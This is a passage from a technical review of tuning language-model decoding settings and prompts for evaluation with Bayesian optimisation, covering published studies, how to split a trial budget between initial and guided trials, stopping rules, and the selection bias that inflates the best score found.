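The gains over the default range from almost nothing to 3.4 points, and the two smallest models gained most on average. Some of this gain would disappear if the default were better, since many developers recommend a lower temperature or top-p. But the recommended settings for gpt-oss-20b are the same as the default, a temperature of 1 and top-p of 1, and AutoDeco still improved its scores by 1.3 points on mathematics and 0.8 on the general benchmarks.

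Wang, Ma and colleagues also searched for the best fixed settings using the test questions themselves. They tried temperatures in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 1, kept the best, and then varied top-p in the same way. AutoDeco scored within one point of the best settings they found. They plot this comparison for only two models, Llama-Nemotron-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AutoDeco's average gains over the default on these models were 1.6 to 3.4 points, so the best fixed settings would gain roughly 0.5 to 4.5 points.

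This is a generous estimate of what a real search could achieve, because settings chosen on the test questions may score well there partly by luck. On the other hand, tuning temperature first and top-p second can miss a better pair. The estimate also doesn't directly cover the four larger models, whose smaller gains from AutoDeco suggest they have less room to improve.

The best fixed settings differed widely between benchmarks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best temperature was 0.8 on BRUMO25, a mathematics competition, but 0.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best top-p was 0.6 on both. Some of the difference in temperature may be noise, but it suggests that an evaluator should tune separately for each benchmark when looking for a model's best score.

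The number of responses matters far more than either decoding setting. At the default settings, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.8% on the mathematics benchmarks with one response and 92.1% when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 responses was correct. This gain of 31 points compares with 1.3 points from using AutoDeco with one response. With 64 responses, AutoDeco raised the score from 92.1% to 94.5%.

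### A Gaussian-process search on Llama models

Xu, Chen and Wen (2025), in *EcoTune*, report larger gains from decoding settings. EcoTune uses a Gaussian process (GP) to tune temperature, the token limit, a repetition penalty and a length penalty. To save tokens, it can test a configuration on only part of a benchmark. The GP therefore predicts the score for each combination of a configuration x and an evaluation size r, and the acquisition function divides expected improvement by expected cost:

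expected improvement(x, r) / expected tokens(x, r).

When trials are ranked by expected gain per token, one that uses few tokens and has a modest expected gain can rank above one that uses many tokens and has a larger gain. EcoTune runs a full-sized trial if that trial's expected gain per token is above a set threshold, and otherwise uses the trial size with the highest expected gain per token.

Each search had 50,000 tokens. The results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

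| Benchmark | HELM leaderboard | Random search | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | EcoTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.6 / 60.2 | 42.4 / 60.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 48.1 / 64.5 |
| HumanEval | 13.4 / 32.9 | 8.5 / 25.6 | 12.2 / 28.3 | 16.5 / 40.9 |
| MedQA | 39.2 / 58.1 | 41.0 / 67.1 | 44.0 / 67.1 | 44.2 / 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.1 / 76.6 | 52.7 / 75.4 | 46.0 / 76.7 | 56.2 / 80.1 |

On average, EcoTune beat the HELM scores by six points and ordinary Bayesian optimisation beat them by less than one, while random search gained nothing. Xu and colleagues report that EcoTune improved Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score by 24.3%, a relative gain equal to eight percentage points.

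There are several reasons to doubt these gains. The budget was only 50,000 tokens, and one pass over all 164 HumanEval problems used about 40,000 of them, at about 244 tokens per problem. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation with full-sized trials could therefore complete only one trial, leaving no other settings to compare. The result on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is even harder to explain. Xu and colleagues list about 10,000 input tokens per question, so the budget would cover only five questions.

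The baseline may also have had a different set-up. The HELM scores came from a public leaderboard, and even random search beat the leaderboard score by nine points on MedQA with Llama-3-8B. A difference in prompts or evaluation software could produce a gap like that.

Finally, Xu and colleagues do not describe test questions separate from those used in the search. EcoTune's 40.9% on HumanEval is 67 of the full 164 problems, so the final score probably includes the questions that guided the search. Across MMLU's 14 high-school subjects and five Llama models, none of the 70 tuned scores was below its starting score. Some should have fallen by chance if the search and the test had used different questions. It is also not obvious how decoding settings could raise Llama-2-13B's score on abstract algebra from 27% to 43%, when the whole answer is a single token and random guessing scores about 25%.

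The 4.8-point gain reported for Llama-2-70B in a further test is an error. The 70B model's baseline scores are identical to the 13B model's tuned scores.

EcoTune also did no better than the default settings in the COMPAS study, which tested it on problems that the search had not used.

### Prompt search on separate test questions

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on held-out questions from seven benchmarks. They compared HELM's prompt, which had no instruction to reason, with four alternatives. The first put the same instruction in the format of the DSPy framework, and the second added an instruction to reason step by step. The third used few-shot examples chosen by random search, and the fourth was optimised with 13 trials of MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO's Bayesian search. All models ran at temperature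 0.

Average accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in the DSPy format and 66.2% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian search, also averaged 66.2%, so it gave no average improvement over that instruction. Random search averaged 66.5%.

With Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, MIPROv2 scored 56.5%, while step-by-step reasoning scored 68.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 questions for comparing prompts on that benchmark, so each measured accuracy had a standard error of about eight points and the search could easily choose a poor prompt. In a separate test of how well Qwen3 4B follows instructions, MIPROv2 scored 78.8% and step-by-step reasoning scored 75.3%.

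Aali and colleagues also compared the models using each one's best prompt on each benchmark, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The clearest case was MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes. OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model had its best prompt. Most of the original gap came from the prompt, because o3-mini is a reasoning model that works through problems whatever the prompt, whereas Claude was running without its reasoning mode.

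Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the best of the five prompts beat HELM's prompt by 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B but only 2.3 for o3-mini. Most leading models now reason before answering, so they probably gain less from better prompts on questions like these.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 cover

EcoTune appears to be the only study from these two years that used Bayesian optimisation to tune several decoding settings and compared the accuracy with published defaults. Its models date from 2023 and 2024. The GPT-5.2 study on drug side effects used a more recent model but tuned only temperature, which had no clear effect on average. No study appears to have used Bayesian optimisation to tune prompts and decoding settings together on a frontier model from late 2026, then measured the gain over the developer's defaults on questions not used for tuning.

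*InferenceBench* (2026) measures the speed of the software that runs a model, not the quality of the model's answers. Two forms of Bayesian optimisation made this software 11.5 and 11.3 times faster than the baseline, while random search made it 10.2 times faster. In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) counted about 9 trillion valid combinations of generation settings in one popular software library. They trained a model to predict accuracy and energy use from a sample of these combinations but, unlike in Bayesian optimisation, did not use its predictions to choose further trials.

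*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) describes a search over 4,480 configurations of models that grade other models' answers. The configurations varied in prompt format and temperature, among other settings. The search used successive halving, which needs no surrogate model. It tested every configuration on 400 instructions, then the best 1,200 configurations on 1,200 instructions, and finally the best 400 on 3,548.

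*CoT-X* (2025) used a Gaussian process to choose a token budget and a pair of models, one of which passes its reasoning to the other. The search reached 97% of the best possible result after testing 15 of 64 configurations. This saved 77% of the trials, although the paper reports 84%. The result is only modest evidence for guided search, because the best of 15 configurations picked at random would, on average, rank about fourth of the 64.

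Abraham, Nguyen and Devatine (2026), in *Bandits in Prod*, came closest to a joint search. They tuned a system that answers HotpotQA questions by looking up Wikipedia passages. The search chose the language model, one of three prompt templates, the number of passages and the temperature. It had to learn while the system was running, from one score for each of 5,000 questions. They then tested the chosen configuration on 500 other questions.

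Abraham and colleagues tested several methods, two of which took the best configuration so far and changed one setting at a time, using past scores to guide the change. Both beat random search, during the run and in the final test. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) did worse than a simple method that also changed one setting at a time but had no surrogate model. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the settings having nearly independent effects, which favours small changes to a good configuration. TPE drew its proposals from a wider region and spent more trials away from the best configuration. They report each method's shortfall from the best configuration but no score for the defaults, so their results don't show how much tuning improves on them.

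## Dividing the budget between initial samples and guided trials

A search with a budget of 60 trials could use 10 for the initial sample and 50 for guided trials, or 30 for each. If the initial sample is too small, the surrogate model's early predictions about the search space may be misleading. If it is too large, most of the budget goes to random search.

### What the initial sample does

The first purpose of the initial sample is to cover the space, so that the search doesn't miss a good region. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) divides each setting's range into M equal parts and runs one trial at the centre of every resulting cell, which takes M^d trials for d settings. With four settings, dividing each range in half takes 16 trials and dividing it into thirds takes 81, which is more than many searches can run in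 total.

The search also uses the initial samples to fit the kernel. A Gaussian process (GP) with four settings and a separate length scale for each has seven numbers to estimate: the four length scales, the prior mean, the prior standard deviation and the noise. Ten noisy scores are not much data for estimating seven numbers. But the search refits the GP after every guided trial, so a poor early fit can improve.

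A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) needs enough trials to separate good configurations from the rest. If the good group is the top 15%, it contains one or two configurations after ten initial trials and four or five after thirty. With only one or two, a single lucky score can determine where the search goes next.

### Random, Latin hypercube and Sobol designs

The simplest initial sample draws every setting at random, which tends to leave gaps. If eight temperatures are drawn at random from between 0 and 2, and that range is divided into eight equal slices, between two and three slices will be empty on average.

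A *Latin hypercube* design prevents this by putting exactly one trial in each slice of every setting's range. It shuffles the slices so that, for example, low temperatures don't always go with low top-p values. A *Sobol sequence* uses a formula to spread points evenly, both over each setting and over combinations of settings. It is easy to extend if the budget grows, whereas a Latin hypercube requires the number of trials in advance. A *Halton sequence* is another evenly spread sequence.

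The choice between random, Latin hypercube and Sobol designs for the initial samples makes little difference. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, counted the trials needed to find the highest point of a test function with four settings. With random initial samples, the total averaged between 17 and 21 trials, depending on the acquisition function and how they fitted the GP. Latin hypercube and Sobol designs saved about 1.4 to 2 trials. Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke (2020), in *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization*, also found small differences between designs, which shrank as the number of settings grew.

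Prompts in a list can't be evenly spaced, so it makes sense to give each one the same number of initial trials. With four prompts and 12 initial trials, each prompt would get three trials at different temperatures. The initial trials should also include the default configuration, to provide a baseline for judging the search's best result.

### How large the initial sample should be

A common rule is to run ten initial trials for each setting being tuned. Jones, Schonlau and Welch recommended about this number from experience in *Efficient Global Optimization* (1998), an influential paper on searching with a GP and expected improvement. They used 21 initial trials for two settings, 33 for three and 65 for six. By this rule, a search over temperature, top-p and the token limit would need about 30 initial trials.

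The main evidence for the rule comes from a different task, predicting a simulation's output across its whole range of inputs. *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* (Loeppky, Sacks and Welch, 2008) examined how many runs a GP needs to do this. In a simulation of cell signalling in yeast, which had four inputs, predictions improved only slightly after 40 runs. A search needs accurate predictions only near the best configurations, and can add trials there later. The simulations also had no noise, so the rule doesn't account for noisy benchmark scores.

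Loeppky et al. suggest counting only the inputs that matter when applying the rule of ten runs per input. They describe an ocean model with seven inputs that a GP predicted well after 36 runs, about half the recommended number, because three of the inputs had almost no effect. But Harari et al. warn that ten runs per input can give poor predictions when the function is complicated or has many inputs.

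Searches often do well with few initial trials. *Investigating Bayesian optimization for expensive-to-evaluate black box functions* (2022) compared one initial trial per setting with ten. Searches that began with the smaller sample did slightly worse on average, but the guided trials soon made up for the missing information.

Bossek and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They used 24 noise-free test functions, each with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 settings, and total budgets from 16 to 512 trials, which made 720 problems. For each problem they tried initial samples from 10% to 100% of the budget, in steps of 10%, with random, Latin hypercube, Sobol and Halton designs. A GP with expected improvement chose the guided trials. Of 576,000 planned searches, 96.5% finished successfully.

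Performance usually fell as the initial sample's share of the budget rose, for every number of settings and every budget tested. A Halton design using 10% of the budget (six trials out of 60, for example) gave the best median result, but each of the 40 combinations of design and size was best on at least one problem. On functions with many separate peaks, the size of the initial sample often made little difference because guided trials were not much better than random ones.

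A larger initial sample worked better on one function with two settings and a budget of 128 trials. Halton designs that used at least 30% of the budget included a point much closer to the optimum than the typical result of any other strategy. When the initial sample took 30% of the budget, none of the 89 guided trials improved on that point. This is weak evidence for larger samples in general, because a Halton design of a given size always has the same points, and one of these may have fallen near the optimum by chance.

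Cheon and colleagues show why a very small initial sample can be costly. They searched a grid of 1,331 points, with three settings, for the single highest point. The GP had the correct kernel from the start, so any waste came from the acquisition function, expected improvement. The average total number of trials was:

| Initial trials | Guided trials | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 94 |
| 16 | 60 | 76 |
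| 35 | 46 | 81 |

Testing grid points at random without repeats would take 666 trials on average, so guided search was much faster with any of these samples. But with only one initial trial, the search wasted trials in the corners of the grid. A GP is most uncertain far from its data, and in a box-shaped space the farthest points are corners. Expected improvement, probability of improvement and upper confidence bound all reward uncertainty, so searches that use them tend to test one corner after another before moving inwards. The search over GPT-5.2's temperature similarly put most of its trials near 0 and 2.

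A corner of the search space for decoding settings might combine the highest temperature with the highest top-p, which is another reason to set a sensible upper limit for each.

In the experiment with four settings, the best initial sample was about three trials, so the 16 in the table is not a general recommendation. Cheon and colleagues advise choosing a generous number when in doubt, because 19 initial trials too many lengthened their search by only five trials in total, while 15 too few lengthened it by 18. But their searches could continue until they found the optimum, and a fixed budget of 24 trials is too small for an initial sample of 35.

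Thompson sampling, which tests the highest point of a random curve drawn from the GP, was almost unaffected by the size of the initial sample, but it needed more trials overall. Changing expected improvement to look two trials ahead instead of one reduced the best initial sample size from 16 to 11 trials and the total from 76 to 73.

### Random search as a yardstick

Random search gives a minimum standard for any split of the budget. If each trial draws a configuration uniformly from the search space, the probability that at least one of n trials falls in the best 5% of the space is

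1 − 0.95^n.

The chance that at least one of n independent random trials lands in the top 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for 10 trials, 79% for 30 and 95% for 59. The formula doesn't depend on the number of settings, which helps explain why random search is hard to beat with a small budget.

However, a configuration in the top 5% may not be good enough. In a list of 5,000 prompts, 250 are in the top 5%, and the best of them could score several points higher than the 250th. If the score barely depends on the settings, the top 5% may be hardly better than the default. The formula also gives only the chance of *testing* a good configuration, and if the scores are noisy, the search may not select it.

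In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated how quickly the gains from random tuning level off. Their paper is mainly about a decoding method that feeds the model a blend of the token just sampled and the other candidate tokens, controlled by a setting called β. They had already measured the accuracy of four open-weight models on two mathematical tasks with many combinations of β, temperature and top-p.

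The simulation tuned one of these settings at a time and left the other two at their defaults. It drew between 1 and 15 values at random, kept the best, and recorded the gain over the first value drawn. After 15 draws, the average gain was about 6.0% to 6.5% for temperature and top-p and nearly 7.5% for β. The temperature and top-p curves had levelled off by then.

Much of this levelling off comes from the small number of values in the grid, which had only three temperatures, four top-p values and six values of β. If each draw is independent, the chance of having tried the best temperature is 87% after five draws. The chance of having tried the best β is 60% after five draws and 94% after 15. The β curve would therefore keep rising for longer even if β mattered no more than the other settings.

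The gains are also measured from a random value. A sensible default is probably better than a random one, so the gain over it would be smaller. When a single setting has only a few plausible values, a handful of trials is enough and a guided search adds little.

### Guided search with small and large budgets

The best acquisition function can depend on how many trials are available. In *Bolt*, Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for comparing search methods on language-model tasks, covering training settings, mixtures of training data, and prompts. Running each search on real models would have cost too much, so they first collected more than 20,000 real results. For the training tasks, they fitted small neural networks to predict the score of any configuration. For prompts, they stored the measured score of every candidate.

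Each search began with 10 initial trials and continued for 200 iterations, and the results are averages over five runs. One task tuned seven settings for training Qwen3-8B on mathematics, including the learning rate and batch size. Thompson sampling led for the first 25 iterations, then other methods overtook it. The three best methods over the full 200 iterations were a version of noisy expected improvement, MES and GIBBON. MES and GIBBON choose trials that should reveal the most about the highest achievable score. GP methods generally beat methods without a GP, including TPE.

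The balance between exploring and exploiting also depended on the budget. Upper confidence bound weights uncertainty by a setting called β, which is unrelated to the blending setting above. A small β made the score rise faster at first, but a larger β tended to give a better final configuration. Chew and colleagues suggest choosing β to suit the available compute.

Yu, Hatterer and colleagues (2026), in *BOCoDe*, found similar changes in rankings in a much larger comparison of 31 methods on 307 problems, mostly from engineering, standard test functions and machine-learning tuning. Standard GP methods led early in the 250-trial searches. Methods that concentrate on a region around the best trial so far started in the middle of the rankings and later moved ahead.

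Choosing Thompson sampling for every short search would be premature, though. Its early lead in the training task comes from five runs on one problem, and Cheon and colleagues found that it needed more trials than other methods on their problem.

The prompt task had 5,014 candidate prompts. Qwen3-14B answered the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 using each one, and the best prompt scored 81.0%. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of 128, 256, 512 or 768 numbers for the GP. Most standard acquisition functions did no better than random search. They improved little after 50 iterations, when the best prompt they had tested was typically 0.7 to 5 points below the optimum.

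The one exception was a version of expected improvement that used all 768 numbers and had a clearly better average result. One lucky run out of five could explain this. Chew and colleagues average the logarithm of the remaining gap, and a run that finds the best prompt exactly gets a value so low that it would be enough to produce the average they report.

Local search did much better. It used noisy expected improvement, but considered only prompts close to the best one found so far:

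1. Start with the half of the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the best prompt.
2. Double the number of candidates after three improvements in a row.
3. Halve it after a run of failures, which was ten in the simpler of the two versions.

When the simpler version tested five prompts per iteration, all five runs found the optimum at every embedding size. Each run used 1,000 guided evaluations, a fifth of the whole list, but a random search of that size would have found the best prompt only about 20% of the time. With one prompt per iteration, the average gaps suggest that roughly two to four of the five runs found the optimum. So embeddings can help find prompts similar to a good one, even when a GP cannot use them to predict scores across the whole list.

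These results are a limited guide to tuning inference settings, because the benchmark's hyperparameter tasks concern training and Chew and colleagues leave decoding settings for future work. The benchmark also doesn't show which number of initial trials is best, because every search used 10, whether it had seven settings or 768 numbers per prompt.

The noise was also unusually small. Most tasks added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. Even if every trial used the same questions, sampling answers at a temperature above zero would add far more than 0.1 points of noise. The main results also credit each search with the best configuration it tested, even if noisy scores would not have identified it. That makes little difference with errors of 0.1 points but could matter a lot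 with errors of 3 points.

*INFEROPT* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared guided and random search on inference settings, though its aim was to save memory and computation while keeping quality close to the original. One task was to choose how much stored context each of 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B should keep. The other was to choose how many experts (specialised subnetworks) each of 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite should use. Each search had 24 trials.

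Their method, InferOpt, adds a cost check to a version of TPE that handles two goals. Before running the model, it calculates how much context a configuration would keep and rejects the configuration if this exceeds a limit, which tightens during the search. The results for the first task use a measure that rewards high quality and low memory together, where higher is better:

| Method | Combined measure |
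|---|---|
| InferOpt | 0.00881 |
| NSGA-II (an evolutionary search) | 0.00795 |
| Random search | 0.00788 |
| TPE for two goals | 0.00778 |

TPE alone did no better than random search, which isn't surprising because there were fewer trials than settings. InferOpt's advantage probably came from the cost check. An evaluator who wants the highest score could similarly reject configurations that would exceed a token budget.

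The second task shows why a method that saves computation well may be the wrong choice for elicitation. The unmodified model scored 19.5% on the 384 questions that guided the search. The best candidate from random search scored 22.4%, while InferOpt's scored 19.3%. Chen and colleagues preferred InferOpt's result because it was closer to the original model's score and used fewer experts. Someone looking for the model's best performance would prefer the 22.4%, although the standard error is about 2 points, so the higher score may be due to chance.

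### Dividing 12,000 responses

Suppose an evaluator can afford 12,000 responses, with one response per question in each trial. The evaluator must decide how many questions to use in each trial before dividing the trials into initial and guided ones. For an accuracy near 60%, three possible choices are:

| Trials × questions | Standard error of each score | Chance of correctly ranking two configurations 4 points apart | Chance that random search tests a top-5% configuration |
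|---|---|---|---|
| 240 × 50 | 6.9 points | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 60 × 200 | 3.5 points | 79% | 95% |
| 24 × 500 | 2.2 points | 90% | 71% |

The ranking figures assume that each trial uses different questions. If all trials use the same ones, the ranking is more reliable for those questions, though not necessarily for new ones.

With 240 small trials, the search will almost certainly test a good configuration, but comparing two scores identifies the better configuration only slightly more often than chance. A Gaussian process (GP) partly solves this by pooling results from similar configurations. Four trials of 50 questions at almost the same temperature are about as informative as one trial of 200 questions. This works only if the noise term is about right and the score changes smoothly between configurations, so it doesn't help with unrelated prompts.

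Small trials also need a large pool of questions. If all 240 trials use the same 50 questions, the search may find a configuration that suits those 50 and does worse on others, and the GP cannot correct that. Drawing a new batch for each trial avoids the problem but makes comparisons between trials noisier.

With 24 trials of 500 questions each, each score is much more reliable, but the search can test few configurations. This would suit choosing between a few prompts or tuning one or two continuous settings, but 24 trials would be too few for a space as large as InferOpt's. Wang, Liu and Awadallah suspected that too few trials caused the drop in EcoOptiGen's score on APPS.

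For two to four settings, 60 trials of 200 questions each are a reasonable compromise. All of these plans use the full response budget, so a final check on held-out questions needs a separate one.

A budget of 60 trials could be split into 10 initial samples and 50 guided trials, or 30 of each. The 10 initial samples have a 40% chance of including a top-5% configuration, while the 30 have a 79% chance. But if guided trials were no better than random ones, both splits would have a 95% chance after all 60 trials. The choice therefore depends on how much better guided trials are than random ones, and how much a larger initial sample improves them.

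A harder target makes the difference clearer. Suppose the search needs a configuration in the best 1% of the space. A random trial succeeds 1% of the time, and suppose each guided trial succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is then

- 1 − 0.99^10 × 0.95^50 = 93% with 10 + 50;
- 1 − 0.99^30 × 0.95^30 = 84% with 30 + 30;
- 1 − 0.99^60 = 45% with 60 random trials.

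To match the 10 + 50 split, the 30 + 30 split's better-informed surrogate would have to raise the success rate of each guided trial from 5% to about 7.6%. That is a large improvement, especially since the 10 + 50 search will also have data from 30 trials after its first 20 guided trials.

This calculation and the results from Bossek and colleagues both support a 10 + 50 split for two or three continuous settings. The case is less certain when scores are noisy, because Bossek and colleagues and Cheon and colleagues compared initial sample sizes without noise. More initial trials would help if the search includes several prompts or scaffolds, since ten trials would test each option only two or three times. They would also help if time is short, because the initial trials can all run at once, while guided trials normally run one after another or in small batches.

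A compromise is to run 10 initial trials and check how well the GP predicts each score when that trial is left out of the fit. If it predicts no better than guessing the average score every time, another five or ten evenly spread trials may be more useful than guided ones. The extra trials may also show that the settings have little effect, in which case tuning will gain little however the budget is divided.

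### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix a budget in advance and use all of it. This makes searches easy to compare and prevents the evaluator from stopping as soon as a lucky score appears.

A search can also stop early if further trials seem unlikely to help. Jones and colleagues stopped when the highest expected improvement anywhere in the space was less than 1% of the best value so far. On four noise-free test functions, where the aim was to find the lowest value, this gave:

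| Function | Settings | Initial trials | Total trials when stopped | Error when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 21 | 28 | 0.2% |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 21 | 32 | 0.1% |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 1.7% |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 65 | 84 | 1.9% |

The rule stopped too early on the last two functions. On Hartman 6, the search needed 121 trials to get within 1% of the optimum. Jones and colleagues give two reasons for the early stopping. The GP treats its fitted length scales as exact, which makes it overconfident, and expected improvement counts the gain from only one more trial when many may remain. Even when the expected gain is only 0.1 points per trial, 30 more trials might add a point or two. Requiring the rule to be met twice in a row reduced the errors on these functions to 0.5% and 0.6%.

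The rule works less well with noisy benchmark scores. In the earlier temperature example, the best observed accuracy was 0.64, so the 1% threshold would be 0.0064. After only two trials, noisy expected improvement peaks at about 0.007, just above the threshold. It is this low even though the search is far from finished, because one more trial with a standard error of 3 points can't be expected to change the estimates much. A search that uses noisy expected improvement to decide when to stop therefore needs a lower threshold and a minimum number of guided trials.

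Another common rule is to stop after a certain number of trials without a new best score. With noisy scores, this can end the search too early, if a lucky early score goes unbeaten while the search is still finding better configurations, or too late, if lucky scores keep it running after it has stopped making progress. Tracking the highest posterior mean instead of the highest observed score reduces both problems.

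Any rule based on the surrogate can fail if the surrogate is wrong, for example because it overestimates how smooth the scores are. Restarting the search can then help. On one function with five settings, Bossek and colleagues estimated that four separate searches of 128 trials would typically get about twice as close to the optimum as one search of 512. A budget of 60 trials is too small for several full searches, but a few random trials near the end can test whether the guided search has missed a better region.

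## Why the best score found is too high, and how to correct it

A search tries many configurations and reports the one with the highest score. That configuration is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score, so the reported score tends to be higher than the configuration would get in a new test. This upward error is called *selection bias*.

### Fifty equal configurations

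Suppose a search tries 50 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each one on a separate set of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so some configuration will score highest by chance even though none is better than the others.

Order statistics describe how the highest of several scores is distributed. If F(v) is the probability that a single score is at most v, then the probability that all n independent scores are at most v is F(v)ⁿ, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out. For 50 normally distributed scores, the highest is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The standard error here is 3.46 points, which makes the average excess 2.25 × 3.46 = 7.8 points, so the search would typically report about 68% for a model whose true score is 60%. In about 99% of such searches, at least one configuration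 would score 65% or more.

The expected error, in percentage points, depends on the number of trials and the number of questions in each:

| Trials | 50 questions each | 200 questions each | 500 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials, and halves when each trial uses four times as many questions. With 12,000 responses in total, the bias would be about 19 points for 240 trials of 50 questions each, and about 4 points for 24 trials of 500.

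The best score from a guided search is also too high. If every configuration is equally good and every trial uses new questions, the luck in each trial is independent of the luck in earlier trials, so how the search picks the next configuration doesn't change the bias.

Real configurations differ in true accuracy, so part of the top score's lead is real. Suppose the 50 true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest observed score would average 70.3%, but the configuration that achieved it would have a true accuracy of 64.4% on average. Only 4.4 points of the apparent 10.3-point improvement over the mean would be real. The search would also typically miss the best configuration it tried, which would have a true accuracy of 66.7% on average.

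*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes these two errors. *Meta-overfitting* is the gap between the chosen configuration's observed and true scores, 5.9 points here. *Test regret* is how far its true score falls below the best true score of any configuration tried, 2.3 points here. Meta-overfitting matters to someone who wants to know how capable the model is, but not to someone who only wants a good configuration.

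### When every trial uses the same questions

Most searches score every configuration on the same tuning set, which makes the 7.8 points an overestimate. With shared questions, an observed score is the sum of four parts:

- the configuration's true accuracy on questions of this kind;
- how easy these particular questions are for every configuration;
- how well they happen to suit this configuration;
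- luck in the model's responses.

Only the last two parts cause selection bias, because easy questions raise the scores of all 50 configurations alike. The difficulty of the questions can still make the final score differ from performance on new questions, but it is as likely to make the score too low as too high.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured these parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores on the same questions had about the same variance as one model's score alone. If the two scores were independent, the difference would have twice that variance, so roughly half the variance of each score must be common to both models. If the same is true of the 50 configurations, the bias falls from 7.8 points to 7.8/√2 = 5.5. Two configurations of one model probably agree on more questions than two different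 models do, which would reduce the bias further.

Wang also separated luck in the responses from the effect of the choice of questions. For most pairs, luck in the responses contributed more to the difference between the two scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from the responses. If we assume it was exactly half, the 5.5 points divide as shown in the first row below. The other rows show the effect of having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results.

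| Responses per question | Total bias | From lucky responses | From suiting these questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 points | 0 | 2.5 |

Lucky responses cause an error in the estimated score on this benchmark. Rerunning the winning configuration on the same 200 questions with fresh responses would remove it. The last column shows the error in estimating the score on new questions, which rerunning the same 200 would never reveal. This error grows with more responses per question, because the search gets better at finding the configuration that suits those 200 questions. Only more questions, or different ones, can reduce it.

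Which error matters depends on the purpose. Sometimes only the given questions matter, and Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks sample a wider ability, so both errors matter.

### Overfitting the tuning set

A longer search can end with worse settings than a shorter one. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* by tuning a small classifier's settings on each of 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples. The error that guided the search fell throughout its 100 steps. The true error, which they could calculate because they had generated the data, fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

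Tuning more settings can produce a worse model. On 13 standard data sets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had a single length scale with one that had a separate length scale for each input. The second is equivalent to the first when all its length scales are equal, so its best possible version is at least as good. After tuning, however, it was significantly worse on most of the data sets. On a heart disease data set, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler classifier, even though it scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

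Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from a common shortcut, tuning the settings on all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. With just two settings to tune, this made the error rate look lower on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points. That is small next to the biases above, but often as large as the differences between competing methods. When they applied a related shortcut to only one of three nearly equal classifiers, that classifier appeared significantly better. When they applied it to all three, the differences were not statistically significant, but the shortcut still inflated that classifier's performance more than the others'. Reporting tuned scores for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because tuning inflates the score more for a model with noisier scores.

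Schneider and colleagues estimated how often tuning backfires by reanalysing seven large collections of tuning runs for trained models. They considered only runs in which at least one configuration that led the search was truly better than the starting one. In about 60% of these runs, the final choice was as good as any earlier leader. In about 10%, it was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. Tuning was often riskier with accuracy than with smoother measures of error, and it was riskier on small data sets than on large ones.

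In one of the collections, two Bayesian optimisation methods were slightly more likely than random search to replace an earlier leader that was in fact better, but they lost less when they did. One of the two also made significantly better final choices. Schneider and colleagues cite another comparison, on 64 data sets, in which Bayesian optimisation's best scores were more inflated than random search's, but its chosen settings did slightly better on new data. One would expect this from a method that concentrates its trials where scores are high, since some of those scores are high for reasons peculiar to the tuning set.

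All of this evidence comes from training settings. A search over inference configurations has the same structure, but randomness in the model's responses adds further noise, and the tuning sets are often smaller.

### Searched scaffolds on competition mathematics

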